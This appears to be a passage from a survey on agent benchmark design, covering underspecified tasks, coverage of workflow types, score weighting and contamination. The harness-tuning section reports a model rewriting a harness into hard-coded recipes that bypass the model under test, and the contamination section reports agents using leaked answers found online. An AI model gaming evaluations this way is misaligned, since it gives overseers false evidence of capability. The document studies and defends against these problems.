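*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful, three-step method for making clear tasks unclear. It starts with tasks that agents can already do, fully or in large part, from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use; TheAgentCompany, which simulates an office; and SWE-Bench Pro.

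**Finding what to remove.** A language model splits the instruction into pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. It gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much a wrong value would harm the result (criticality), and another for how easily the agent could work out the value (guessability). The priority for removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file scores high because the agent can't guess it, but the agent can find the name of an input file by listing the folder, so that name scores lower.

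To remove a piece of information, the model deletes it or replaces it with something vaguer. In a spreadsheet task, the original instruction is to colour the header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code. The altered instruction may omit the colour or replace it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".

Pu and colleagues run agents several times on each altered task, without a user to ask. They label the task "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if the outcomes vary, and "benign" if every run succeeds. They discard an altered task when all the runs fail the original grader in the same way but have correctly done what the new instruction asks. For example, cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users leaves a clear request for all users. A grader that still checks for the younger group would wrongly fail an agent that returns everyone.

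These labels depend on the agents that Pu and colleagues used. A better agent might find information in the files that the others missed, which would turn an outcome-critical gap into a benign one. Designers therefore need to repeat the check as agents improve.

Pu and colleagues ran the final set of 285 variants with and without a simulated user who knew the original instruction. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three runs, averaged over the models.

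| | Complete request | Information removed | Information removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Some of the first drop may be chance, because the reference models had already solved the MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro tasks used. The outcome-critical variants give stronger evidence that the missing information mattered. On the MCP-Atlas variants of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 14% and recovered to 70% when it could ask questions.

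Models that asked the user questions more often did not always improve more. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet both gained 32 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents notice missing information unprompted, because Pu and colleagues added a note to the agents' instructions saying that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask the user for it. A manager who knew to write that note could have supplied the information instead.

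### Making guesses fail

An unclear request doesn't test whether an agent notices missing details if the agent can get them right by luck. For example, an agent ordering a meal in a phone app may accept the default drink without noticing that there was a choice. If the user happened to want that drink, the grader can't distinguish this agent from one that asked.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, prevent this in their 240 phone tasks by giving every detail that an instruction may omit a value other than the default. If the app offers Coke by default, the user wants Coke Zero. They fix the user's full wishes first, for instance a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, and derive instructions at up to four levels of clarity:

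- Detailed instructions give the wishes and the steps in the app.
- Standard instructions give all the wishes but not the steps.
- Incomplete instructions ask only for a Filet-O-Fish meal.
- Ambiguous instructions ask for "a hamburger meal".

A simulated user knows the full wishes but reveals them only at the incomplete and ambiguous levels, and only when the agent asks. The grader checks the same wishes at every level.

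AutoGLM, an agent that could not ask questions in this test, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Another agent, Fairy, could ask questions and completed some tasks with incomplete instructions. When the researchers reran those tasks with questions disabled, Fairy failed all of them. Its success rate could not have risen, because the rerun included only tasks it had already completed, but a fall to zero is good evidence that Fairy had needed the answers.

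However, defaults exist largely because they suit most people, and a person who doesn't mention the drink often doesn't care about it. *AmbiBench* always treats accepting a default for an omitted detail as wrong, so it penalises an assumption that would usually be right in a restaurant.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what it costs. If p is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, L the cost of the mistake and c the cost of interrupting somebody, the agent should ask when

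p × L > c

If correcting a wrong ledger entry takes an hour and answering a question takes the manager five minutes, the agent should ask whenever its guess is more than about 8% likely to be wrong. A benchmark in which every guess about missing information is wrong can't test whether an agent weighs the risk of an hour's correction against a five-minute question.

Agents respond to some extent to how the prompt describes the user's availability. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a user who was waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points of partial credit.

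Trinh and colleagues penalise needless questions by scoring agents on both the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions scores 14.5%. But a question about anything outside the list of gaps counts as irrelevant, even if a real colleague would have thought it sensible. A fairer way to discourage needless questions would be to include tasks in which the obvious assumption is correct and deduct points for each question. The benign variants in *LHAW* could serve as such tasks.

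### One score or separate tracks

Designers who accept unclear requests still have to decide whether to count them in the main score.

The best argument for a separate track for unclear requests is that doing the work and noticing what is missing are different abilities, and a combined score depends on an arbitrary mix of the two. Suppose agent A completes 90% of clear tasks and 20% of unclear ones, and agent B completes 80% and 50%. If a fifth of the tasks are unclear, A scores 76% overall and B scores 74%. If two fifths are unclear, A scores 62% and B scores 68%, so the designer's choice of mix determines which agent ranks higher. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) avoids this by providing separate reference answers for clarification and planning. Its clarification references contain 4.53 unstated requirements per task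 on average.

Separation also makes faulty tasks easier to find. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a growing share of agents' remaining failures come from flaws in the tasks. If some tasks leave out information on purpose, a reviewer reading a failed run has to work out whether the designer intended the gap.

The best argument for a single test is that requests at work don't come labeled as unclear. A separate clarification track reveals to the agent that something is missing, much as in *LHAW*, so it can't measure whether the agent would have noticed. Developers also work hardest on the score that people quote, so they have little reason to improve clarification if it counts only in a secondary table. Trinh and colleagues object that a benchmark of complete tasks gives an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same credit as one that asks.

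These arguments concern different stages of an evaluation, so a designer can satisfy both. The designer can give agents an unlabelled mix of clear and unclear tasks, then report results for the two groups separately. The firm in the invoice example could then weight the groups by how often its own managers leave something out. A public leaderboard with a single score still needs a weighting, and the *RealSWE* figures can't provide it because they count short requests, not requests that a competent colleague would have had to ask about.

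## Covering different kinds of workflow

A benchmark could have a thousand realistic tasks with clear success criteria and still test only one kind of work. If every task consists of reading records, applying a rule and reporting a figure, a high score is weak evidence of how well the agent would do jobs that involve trying something, checking the result and trying again, or waiting for someone's approval.

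### Structure and subject matter

Four questions define a workflow archetype:

- Which steps depend on the results of other steps?
- Where does the worker have to choose between courses of action?
- Does the work loop back on itself?
- Whom must the worker consult, and at what point?

None of them concerns the subject of the work, so tasks can share a domain without sharing a structure, and vice versa.

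| | Gather, combine, report | Try, check, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeeping** | Report the total of overdue invoices | Find out why the ledger and the bank statement disagree |
| **Software** | List every outdated library that a program uses | Find out why a program fails its tests |

To total the overdue invoices, the agent has to read all the files, but it can read them in any order. To reconcile the ledger with the bank statement, it has to guess the cause of a mismatch, such as a payment entered twice, then correct it and compare the two again. What it finds determines what it tries next. A programmer fixing a failing test works in much the same way, with different files and tools.

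Occupation is therefore a poor guide to a task's structure, since a bookkeeper does both of the jobs in the top row. *Agents' Last Exam* spreads its tasks over many professions, but that alone doesn't ensure a spread of archetypes. Structure is also separate from tools and difficulty. The report is longer and harder with two hundred invoices than with six, and the agent might use a spreadsheet instead of the accounting package, but the steps depend on one another in the same way.

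A workflow's structure can greatly affect scores within a single domain. In *NIBench*, where every task concerns brain scans, removing the written protocol lowered the scores of the best open-weight models far more on tasks with several processing steps than on single-tool tasks.

### An older vocabulary

Designers of office software needed terms for the structure of work long before LLM agents existed. In *Workflow Patterns*, van der Aalst, ter Hofstede and colleagues (2003) catalogued the ways steps can follow one another in order to compare commercial workflow systems, which are programs that route a case, such as a loan application, from one activity to the next.

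Several of their examples concern an insurance claim. After a clerk registers the claim, work begins on both checking the customer's policy and assessing the damage. The evaluation starts once both are finished and leads either to a payment or to a conversation with the customer. The invoice job contains the same patterns.

| Pattern | Meaning | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One step starts after another has finished | Compute the total, then enter it in the ledger |
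| Parallel split | Several steps can go ahead at once or in any order | Read the six invoices |
| Synchronisation | A step waits for several others | The total needs all six amounts |
| Exclusive choice | The worker takes one of several branches | Count the invoice, or leave it out |
| Iteration | The worker repeats a step | The manager objects, and the agent revises the report |

These patterns cover only part of what an archetype has to record. Van der Aalst and colleagues catalogue the order of activities but leave out how work is assigned to people and how exceptions are handled. Both matter for agents, because a job changes when the manager must approve the total before it goes into the ledger, or when one of the scans turns out to be unreadable.

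A workflow system also follows steps set in advance, whereas an end-to-end benchmark lets the agent choose its own. The archetype should therefore describe dependencies that hold whichever steps the agent takes. For example, the total depends on all six amounts even if the agent reads them from a single exported list.

Archetypes have no natural number, so a designer has to decide how finely to divide workflows, and that decision affects the score. The catalogue of patterns later grew to 43, and Börger's *Modeling Workflow Patterns from First Principles* reduced those to eight categories, four for sequential work and four for parallel work. Real jobs also combine several patterns.

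### How benchmarks sort their tasks

Few benchmarks sort tasks purely by structure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* has a hierarchy of four levels:

1. The domain, such as travel or retail, comes with its own records and tools.
2. The capability is one of 36 labels for what a task calls on.
3. The scenario gives the simulated customer a goal and a point at which to stop.
4. The contract lists the checks that a run has to pass.

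The capability labels show which parts of the business the tasks touch without prescribing the steps an agent takes. They help find gaps in coverage but don't describe how the steps depend on one another. The contracts give more information about this. Only 235 of the 555 tasks require two or more particular actions, and 133 have more than one capability label. Most of the tasks may therefore have a fairly simple structure, although the agent might need several lookups before it can take the one action the contract names.

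*LongWoF-Bench* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, has a definition of long workflows that is very close to the idea of an archetype. What makes a workflow long is that later decisions depend on constraints, states or files established earlier, however many steps it has. Its four families, however, follow the kind of deliverable:

| Family | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Code generation | 341 |
| Rule following | 159 |
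| Mathematical reasoning | 151 |
| Agent-environment synthesis (building packages of several connected files) | 127 |

One task in the last family is to build a cruise-control system for a car. The agent writes a controller, tunes it, simulates a drive and reports the results, and all the files must be consistent. Much of the work is a loop of adjusting and testing. A code-generation task could easily have the same loop, and the two tasks would then belong to different families but the same archetype.

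*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two because it classifies each of its 100 medical tasks by both specialty and type of clinical workflow. It uses 21 specialties, such as cardiology, and four workflow types with subtypes. The type "workup and risk stratification", for instance, includes evaluating an abnormal laboratory result and following up an incidental finding, both of which a cardiologist or an endocrinologist might do.

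These types reflect the purpose of the work, though, and tasks with different purposes may have the same structure. Liu and colleagues grade the tasks through checkpoints that follow a consistent order: retrieve the patient's data, reason about them, place orders or prescriptions, and write the documentation. In a hospital, the results of a test the doctor ordered may overturn the plan and restart the process. A benchmark could cover every specialty and all four workflow types without including that loop.

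### What real work contains

Designers who want to know which kinds of work benchmarks neglect have reasonably good data on occupations and much weaker data on structure.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks with employment in the United States. A language model assigned a sample of the tasks to domains and skills from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time. Benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Some other fields hardly appear, even though they consist largely of work at a computer.

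| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since developers favour work that they can easily describe and verify.

A category counts as covered if at least one example falls into it. By this measure, the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain categories and 85.4% of the skill categories. The second figure doesn't show how evenly the examples are spread, because a category with one example counts as much as a category with thousands. The benchmarks give far more attention to getting information and working with computers than the importance of these skills at work justifies, but very little to interaction with other people.

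That last gap is partly structural, because someone who has to consult a colleague must wait for an answer and may have to change course. Otherwise the study measures subjects and skills. It uses Robert Wood's 1986 definition of task complexity, which combines the number of distinct steps, the interdependence between them, and change during the work. It measures only the number of steps because the other two are hard to estimate from task descriptions, even though they distinguish most archetypes.

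*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) provides data on the structure of automated work. It analyses 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting language models to email, databases and other services. Each template is a graph of steps, so a program can read its structure directly.

| Structure | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| A single chain of steps | 23.27% |
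| Branches that merge again | 22.32% |
| Contains a cycle | 18.92% |
| Several separate parts | 18.74% |

A benchmark of simple chains would therefore miss most of the structures that people build with this tool. But the percentages are a poor basis for deciding how many tasks of each kind to write, because many of the templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and private workflows may look different. Also, some of the cycles probably only go through a list one item at a time, rather than trying a repair and testing it.

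One of the templates handles invoices. Somebody uploads a file to Slack, software converts the scan to text, and a Claude model extracts the supplier and the amounts. Code then checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. In doubtful cases, the workflow messages a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. The workflow combines sequential steps, several choices and a consultation with a person, but the template's author set nearly all of this structure in advance. An agent given only the manager's request would have to work out that it needed to check for duplicates.

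Such consultation is rare in the templates. Tang and colleagues found a human approval step between the model and an outside action in only 2.78% of them. Offices may need approvals more often than this figure implies, because people may publish templates mainly for work they are happy to automate from end to end, and the search counted only explicit signs of approval. A designer who copied the n8n percentages would include very few tasks with an approval step, whereas the employment data suggest including many more tasks that involve other people.

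### Building tasks from tool sequences

An author who writes tasks one at a time tends to repeat familiar structures. Keren and colleagues try to avoid this with TASTE, a method that first chooses a varied set of tool sequences and then writes a task around each one. A tool sequence is the list of tool names in the reference solution, without details such as customer numbers. They used TASTE to build τᶜ-Bench, which has as many tasks as τ²-bench in the same three customer-service domains.

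**Sampling.** A simple statistical model proposes each next tool on the basis of the previous two. It keeps separate counts for sequences that a language model has judged plausible and for those it has judged implausible. Apart from a temperature setting, the chance of choosing a tool is proportional to

S⁺ / S⁻

where S⁺ is the estimated probability that the tool follows the previous two in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is the same probability in implausible ones. A tool with an S⁺ of 10% and an S⁻ of 40% gets a weight of only 0.25. The sampler thus learns to avoid mistakes such as changing a reservation that the agent has just cancelled. After 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging in the airline domain, 86.7% of its sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when the tools were picked at random.

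**Clustering.** The trained model produces 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls, and a program groups similar ones. It measures how far apart two sequences are by the cheapest set of edits that turns one into the other:

| Edit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replace a tool with one that has a similar function | 0.33 |
| Replace a tool with another of the same type (both read data, or both change it) | 0.66 |
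| Replace a tool with one of the other type | 1 |
| Add or remove a tool | 1 |

Suppose two sequences both begin by looking up a reservation. One then searches for direct flights and changes the booking, while the other searches for one-stop flights and cancels it. The distance between them is 0.33 + 0.66 = 0.99. The program divides the sequences into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks and keeps the most central sequence from each, so the final set is varied without being filled with unusual sequences.

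A language model then writes the task by inventing a customer whose requests call for that sequence, along with the database records. To pass a validity check, the task must be solved by an agent given a shuffled list of the correct calls with some details missing. In a test on tasks whose faults were already known, nearly all the tasks that passed were valid, but the check also rejected 17% to 25% of the valid tasks.

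Hardening uses another model to make the customer less helpful and add misleading records, without changing the correct sequence. In one airline task, the original customer gives the reservation numbers and cooperates. In the hardened version, the customer withholds the numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level and demands $150 in compensation when the correct amount is $50.

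The 278 tasks cost $725 to generate. Their reference sequences are more varied than those of the original benchmark by every measure in the table, which gives the original value first and the new one second.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 30 → 50 of 50 | 75 → 114 of 114 | 94 → 114 of 114 |
| Average edit distance between tasks | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
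| Distinct tool combinations as a share of all combinations | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Average number of calls | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |

Some of this gain comes from length, because longer sequences have more places to differ. Relative to the average number of calls, the edit distance between airline tasks fell from about 1.3 to 0.7. The share of distinct combinations is better evidence of variety, since longer sequences would normally contain more repeats. TASTE's sampler also produced more variety when lengths were held equal. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly for 100 airline sequences, produced 56 different ones with a distinct-combination share of 0.49, while the sampler produced 68 with a share of 0.84. Nobody checked how many of these sequences were plausible.

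Variety of this kind can reduce realism. In one retail task, the customer asks three separate times for the list of product categories, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. The sampler uses only the previous two calls, so it can't detect that a sequence keeps returning to the same request, and the model that writes the scenario has to make up a reason for the repetition.

### How much of the fall is due to coverage

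Keren and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. The two ranges aren't quite comparable, because the 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts, while the original scores come from single attempts. The drop is still large when only single-attempt scores are compared.

| | Original → new, GPT-5.2 as the customer | Original → new, Gemini-3-Flash as the customer |
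|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.34 |
| Retail | 0.87 → 0.55 | 0.88 → 0.44 |
| Telecom | 0.94 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 0.55 |

The new tasks differ from the old ones in their tool sequences, their length and their hardening, and any of these could lower the score. An additional experiment isolates the hardening. Two agents attempted airline and retail tasks before and after Gemini had hardened them, with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, and their success rates were 36% to 55% lower afterwards. Hardening therefore multiplied the scores by a factor h between 0.45 and 0.64. If c is the corresponding factor for moving from the original tasks to the new ones before hardening, then

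new score / original score = c × h

For Gemini-3-Flash on the airline tasks, the left-hand side is 0.34/0.72 = 0.47, so c lies between 0.74 and 1.05. On the retail tasks, c lies between 0.78 and 1.11. By this estimate, the broader and longer sequences lowered the agent's score by at most about a quarter, and possibly not at all.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that the range for h applies to Gemini-3-Flash, and because c mixes several effects. Longer tasks are harder, but the customers in the unhardened tasks have deliberately clear, step-by-step instructions, which make those tasks easier and could hide a real loss from unfamiliar tool combinations.

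Results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps, also suggest that hardening is the main cause. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| | Original tasks | New tasks | New tasks, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

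Before hardening, three of the four models did better on the new tasks than on the original ones, and Claude did about equally well on both. The sample is small, with 24 original tasks, 50 new ones and one run of each.

Structure may still matter. Within the customer-service benchmarks, agents scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with long reference sequences than on those with short ones, and 16 to 31 points lower when a larger share of the calls changed data. But the large fall on τᶜ-Bench is mainly evidence that agents struggle with evasive customers and misleading records. To measure the effect of coverage, researchers would have to make the original tasks harder in the same way and compare sequences of equal length.

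### Reference sequences and open routes

TASTE measures coverage by reference sequences but grades its tasks on the final state of the database, so an agent may use a different sequence from the reference. If agents often did so, a benchmark with 50 different reference sequences might exercise far fewer distinct sequences.

Keren and colleagues checked this by instead measuring the sequence from each task's shortest successful run, or the reference sequence when no run had succeeded. The share of distinct combinations still rose from 0.43 to 0.80 in the airline domain and from 0.33 to 0.66 in retail. The telecom results are weaker. The share rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but the average edit distance increased by only 6%, and the number of distinct sequences fell from 107 to 102.

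The agents probably stayed close to the reference sequences because the tasks leave them little choice. The prompt used to write the tasks calls for "forced ordering", meaning that no other order of actions should solve the task. The customer makes one request, waits for the agent to confirm it, and then makes the next. These requests largely determine the steps, even though the grader doesn't. The agent still has to choose the right tool for each request and fill in the details correctly, but it has less need to plan the work as a whole. A test of different archetypes ought to include that planning.

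Reference sequences and open routes are compatible if designers use the sequences only to plan a varied set of tasks. As a measure of structure, sequences are too sensitive to order. The many possible orders for opening six invoices give different sequences of files for one archetype. (TASTE would treat these as identical, since it ignores which file a tool opens, but it would count a difference if the agent wrote the email before the ledger entry.)

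A dependency graph avoids this problem. It records, for example, that the total depends on all six amounts and that the ledger entry and the email both depend on the total. Every correct order of work fits the same graph, so designers can compare tasks by their graphs and let the customer state the whole request at the start. Designers would still have to choose between methods, such as reading the scans or exporting a list, but they could define the graph by the facts the agent needs rather than how it gets them.

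### Weighting the score

Covering several archetypes doesn't help a reader much if one of them dominates the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks of one archetype, which an agent passes 90% of the time, and 20 tasks spread evenly over four others, which it passes 30% of the time. If wₐ is the weight of archetype a and pₐ the agent's pass rate on it, the score is

score = Σ wₐpₐ

and the result depends heavily on the weights.

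| Weights | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By number of tasks (plain average) | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% | 78% |
| Equal for each archetype | (90% + 4 × 30%) / 5 | 42% |
| Half for the common archetype, half for the rest | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% | 60% |

The plain average is the right summary when the mix of tasks matches the mix of work. If four fifths of the jobs a firm would hand over are of the common kind, it can expect about 78% of all the jobs to succeed. Often, though, an archetype has 80 tasks because such tasks are easy to write or check, and then the 78% reflects what was convenient for the designers more than the work any firm needs done.

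Averaging by archetype is better for judging how broadly an agent can work, or when nobody knows where people will use it. It prevents a developer from raising the score much by improving only on the most common kind of task. But the score also depends on how the designer draws the categories, so it can change even when the agent doesn't. Splitting the large archetype into two, each still passed at 90%, raises the score from 42% to 50%. Merging the four small ones instead raises it to 60%.

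Weighting archetypes equally also makes the score less certain, because the small archetypes have only five tasks each. With one run per task, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the plain average. A designer who plans to report an equally weighted average should therefore write more tasks for the small archetypes.

The same problem arises with domains. *CRM-Agent-Bench* has 125 customer support tasks and 18 sales tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano tie at 64.32% overall, but GPT-4.1 Nano passes 81% of the retail tasks and only 32% of the customer support tasks, while Nemotron's results are more even. Muse Glimmer 30B ranks twelfth overall but first in customer support. A company that used the overall ranking to pick an agent for its support desk would choose badly.

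Benchmark developers can publish the pass rate and number of tasks for each workflow type so that users can choose their own weights. A firm could then count how many of last month's jobs were reports, how many were reconciliations and how many needed approval, and weight the pass rates accordingly to compute its own average. If it planned to let the agent do all of these jobs unsupervised, it should also check the lowest pass rate, since a good average can hide a kind of job that the agent nearly always gets wrong.

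## Telling general competence from memorisation

An agent that passes many kinds of task may be good at organising work in general, or it may have passed for a reason that won't help it with new tasks. The model may have memorised answers in training, or learned a fixed procedure that fits every task written to one pattern. The agent may have come across benchmark material, such as a published solution, while working. Or its developers may have tuned the harness to the benchmark.

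### What a changed invoice reveals

Suppose the invoice task, its three invoices and its answer of 1,400 have been on the web for a year. A model trained on that page could report 1,400 without opening a file. To catch this, the designer changes the suppliers' names and the amounts. Invoice A is now for 1,200, and invoice C is for 900, of which the firm has paid 300. The correct total is now 1,800, so a model that reports 1,400 from memory fails.

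A model that has learned the procedure still passes when the names and amounts change, because it can follow the same steps: drop every invoice that is 30 days overdue or less, subtract part payments and add up the rest. To detect a model that applies the procedure by rote, the designer has to change the task so that the procedure gives the wrong answer. For example, the designer could add a credit note for 150 from the supplier of invoice A, which reduces what the firm owes but isn't covered by the procedure.

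| Version of the task | Correct total | Recalled answer | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| New names and amounts | 1,800 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Original with a credit note for 150 | 1,250 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

One failure on the last version is weak evidence of memorisation, since a good bookkeeper might also overlook a credit note. A large fall in the pass rate across many changes to the procedure would be stronger evidence, provided that equally difficult changes that leave the procedure intact don't cause a similar fall.

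Each of the four explanations leaves its own traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Recalled answer | The model reproduces details of the solution without seeing the files, and fails when the data change |
| Learned template | The agent copes with new data but fails when the conditions or the necessary steps change |
| Material found during the run | The log shows a page or file that contains the task or its answer |
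| Tuned harness | The harness contains facts about the benchmark, and its advantage disappears on other tasks |

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified's tests in a February 2026 study, it also looked for recalled answers. The first sign of recall was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework used in the task, had gained such a parameter around version 4.1.

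To see how widespread this was, the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and original fix, as well as 15 turns with each model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the information itself, and people reviewed the examples that the company published.

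All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's ID. It produced the description and the fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right method and added a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.
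- Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word. But the fix deleted that comment, so the quotation shows that the model remembered the project's older code, which an agent receives with the task anyway.

The Gemini example is hard to explain without memorisation, but the study doesn't show how much memorisation raised scores. OpenAI published examples instead of a count of tasks, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning may still solve the task by working it out. The company also left out reasoning models, the kind people mostly use as agents, and acknowledges that the three models it tested probably differ in capability. Even the `edit_only` case could be read as either competence or memorisation. Knowing Django's release notes is part of a Django programmer's skill, but here that knowledge supplied a name from a later version of the software, which the tests happened to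 require.

A weakness of the method is that the questioner knows the answer. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) avoids this. Experts split each task's description into pieces, from broad to specific, and reveal them to the model round by round. The model never sees the project's files, the fix or the tests. A reply counts as evidence of memorisation if it names the affected files, describes the logic of the repair or reproduces lines of the patch. The early rounds give the strongest evidence, because a good programmer might guess the repair once most of the description is visible.

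OpenAI's questioning also found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Answers found during the run

A model that has never seen a benchmark can still find its answers if the agent has access to the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web to answer medical questions. They distinguish three levels of leakage and detect each one from the agent's log:

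1. The search results include pages associated with the benchmark. A program finds these by matching web addresses against a list.
2. The agent opens a page that contains the question but not the answer. A program measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
3. The agent opens a page that contains both. A language model reads the page and decides, and on one benchmark it found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified, with no false alarms.

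On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions was over 95%. Gemini Deep Research also opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raises scores by up to 4%, but the estimate is unreliable. The largest effect was on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those for which its searches found no benchmark page. These two sets may differ in difficulty. The log also shows a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can hardly have added more than 2 points.

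An office agent might similarly find a public copy of the invoice task or a leftover solution file. Designers can block web access, but then they can't test work that needs it. If they allow access, they have to read the logs, as Wang and colleagues did, and decide how to treat runs in which the agent saw the answer.

### Harnesses tuned to a benchmark

Developers improve a harness by watching an agent fail and changing the prompts, tools or code around the model. Some now automate this with a second model that reads the failures and proposes the changes. If they use the same tasks to improve the harness and to report the score, the harness can end up containing the answers.

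Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harness of a very small model until the agent passed every task used for tuning. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, listing where 47 kinds of object are usually found and including a recipe for each type of task. It never called the small model, so the agent's 100% score was no evidence about that model.

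They divide the gain from a new harness into three parts. The first is what the agent loses when they disable every shortcut they can find in the harness. The second is what the old harness gains from the same amount of computing, for example by taking a majority vote over several attempts. The remainder is the most that a better design could have contributed. In the 21 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method with a clear gain, shortcuts explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing 14%.

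Shortcuts explained most of the gain on ALFWorld and LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, but at most 23% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, two of the five improved harnesses for SWE-bench Verified did worse than the original harness on other SWE-bench tasks, so a gain without a visible shortcut may still not carry over.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses on 45 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score over three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

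Other attempts have produced gains that do transfer. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compares two tuning methods on two benchmarks of secure programming. With an existing method, tuning a harness on one benchmark lowered its score on the other, from 42.9 to 39.3 in one case and from 46.7 to 36.7 in the other. The new method separates general improvements from fixes for one benchmark and carries over only the general ones, and the scores rose to 57.1 and 70.0. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 300 recorded runs on unrelated tasks to improve strong agents on several benchmarks. A higher benchmark score from a new harness can therefore reflect real improvement, and developers can show this by testing the harness on a benchmark they didn't use for tuning.

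### What each defence leaves open

**Private tasks** keep answers out of training data and off the web. OpenAI recommends them for this reason, though they cost more to write and grade. Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, and an evaluator who tests a commercial model normally has to send the tasks to the company that runs it. If a private task follows a pattern common in public ones, a model can still solve it with a learned template.

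**Fresh tasks** postdate the model's training. In *Claw-Eval-Live*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) plan to produce a new set every quarter. They group the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public collection of add-ons for agents, into types of workflow, then write tasks in proportion to each type's popularity. The first set has 105 tasks in 22 families, with fixed files and services so that everyone tests on the same material. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 66.7% of the tasks.

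The benchmark's developers add new tasks mainly to keep up with what people want agents to do, but new tasks also prevent agents from succeeding by recalling old answers. This protection weakens as a task set ages, because the published tasks stay the same and model developers can train on them. An agent may also succeed on new tasks by following a memorised template, since a new monthly reconciliation task may need exactly the same steps as one from last quarter.

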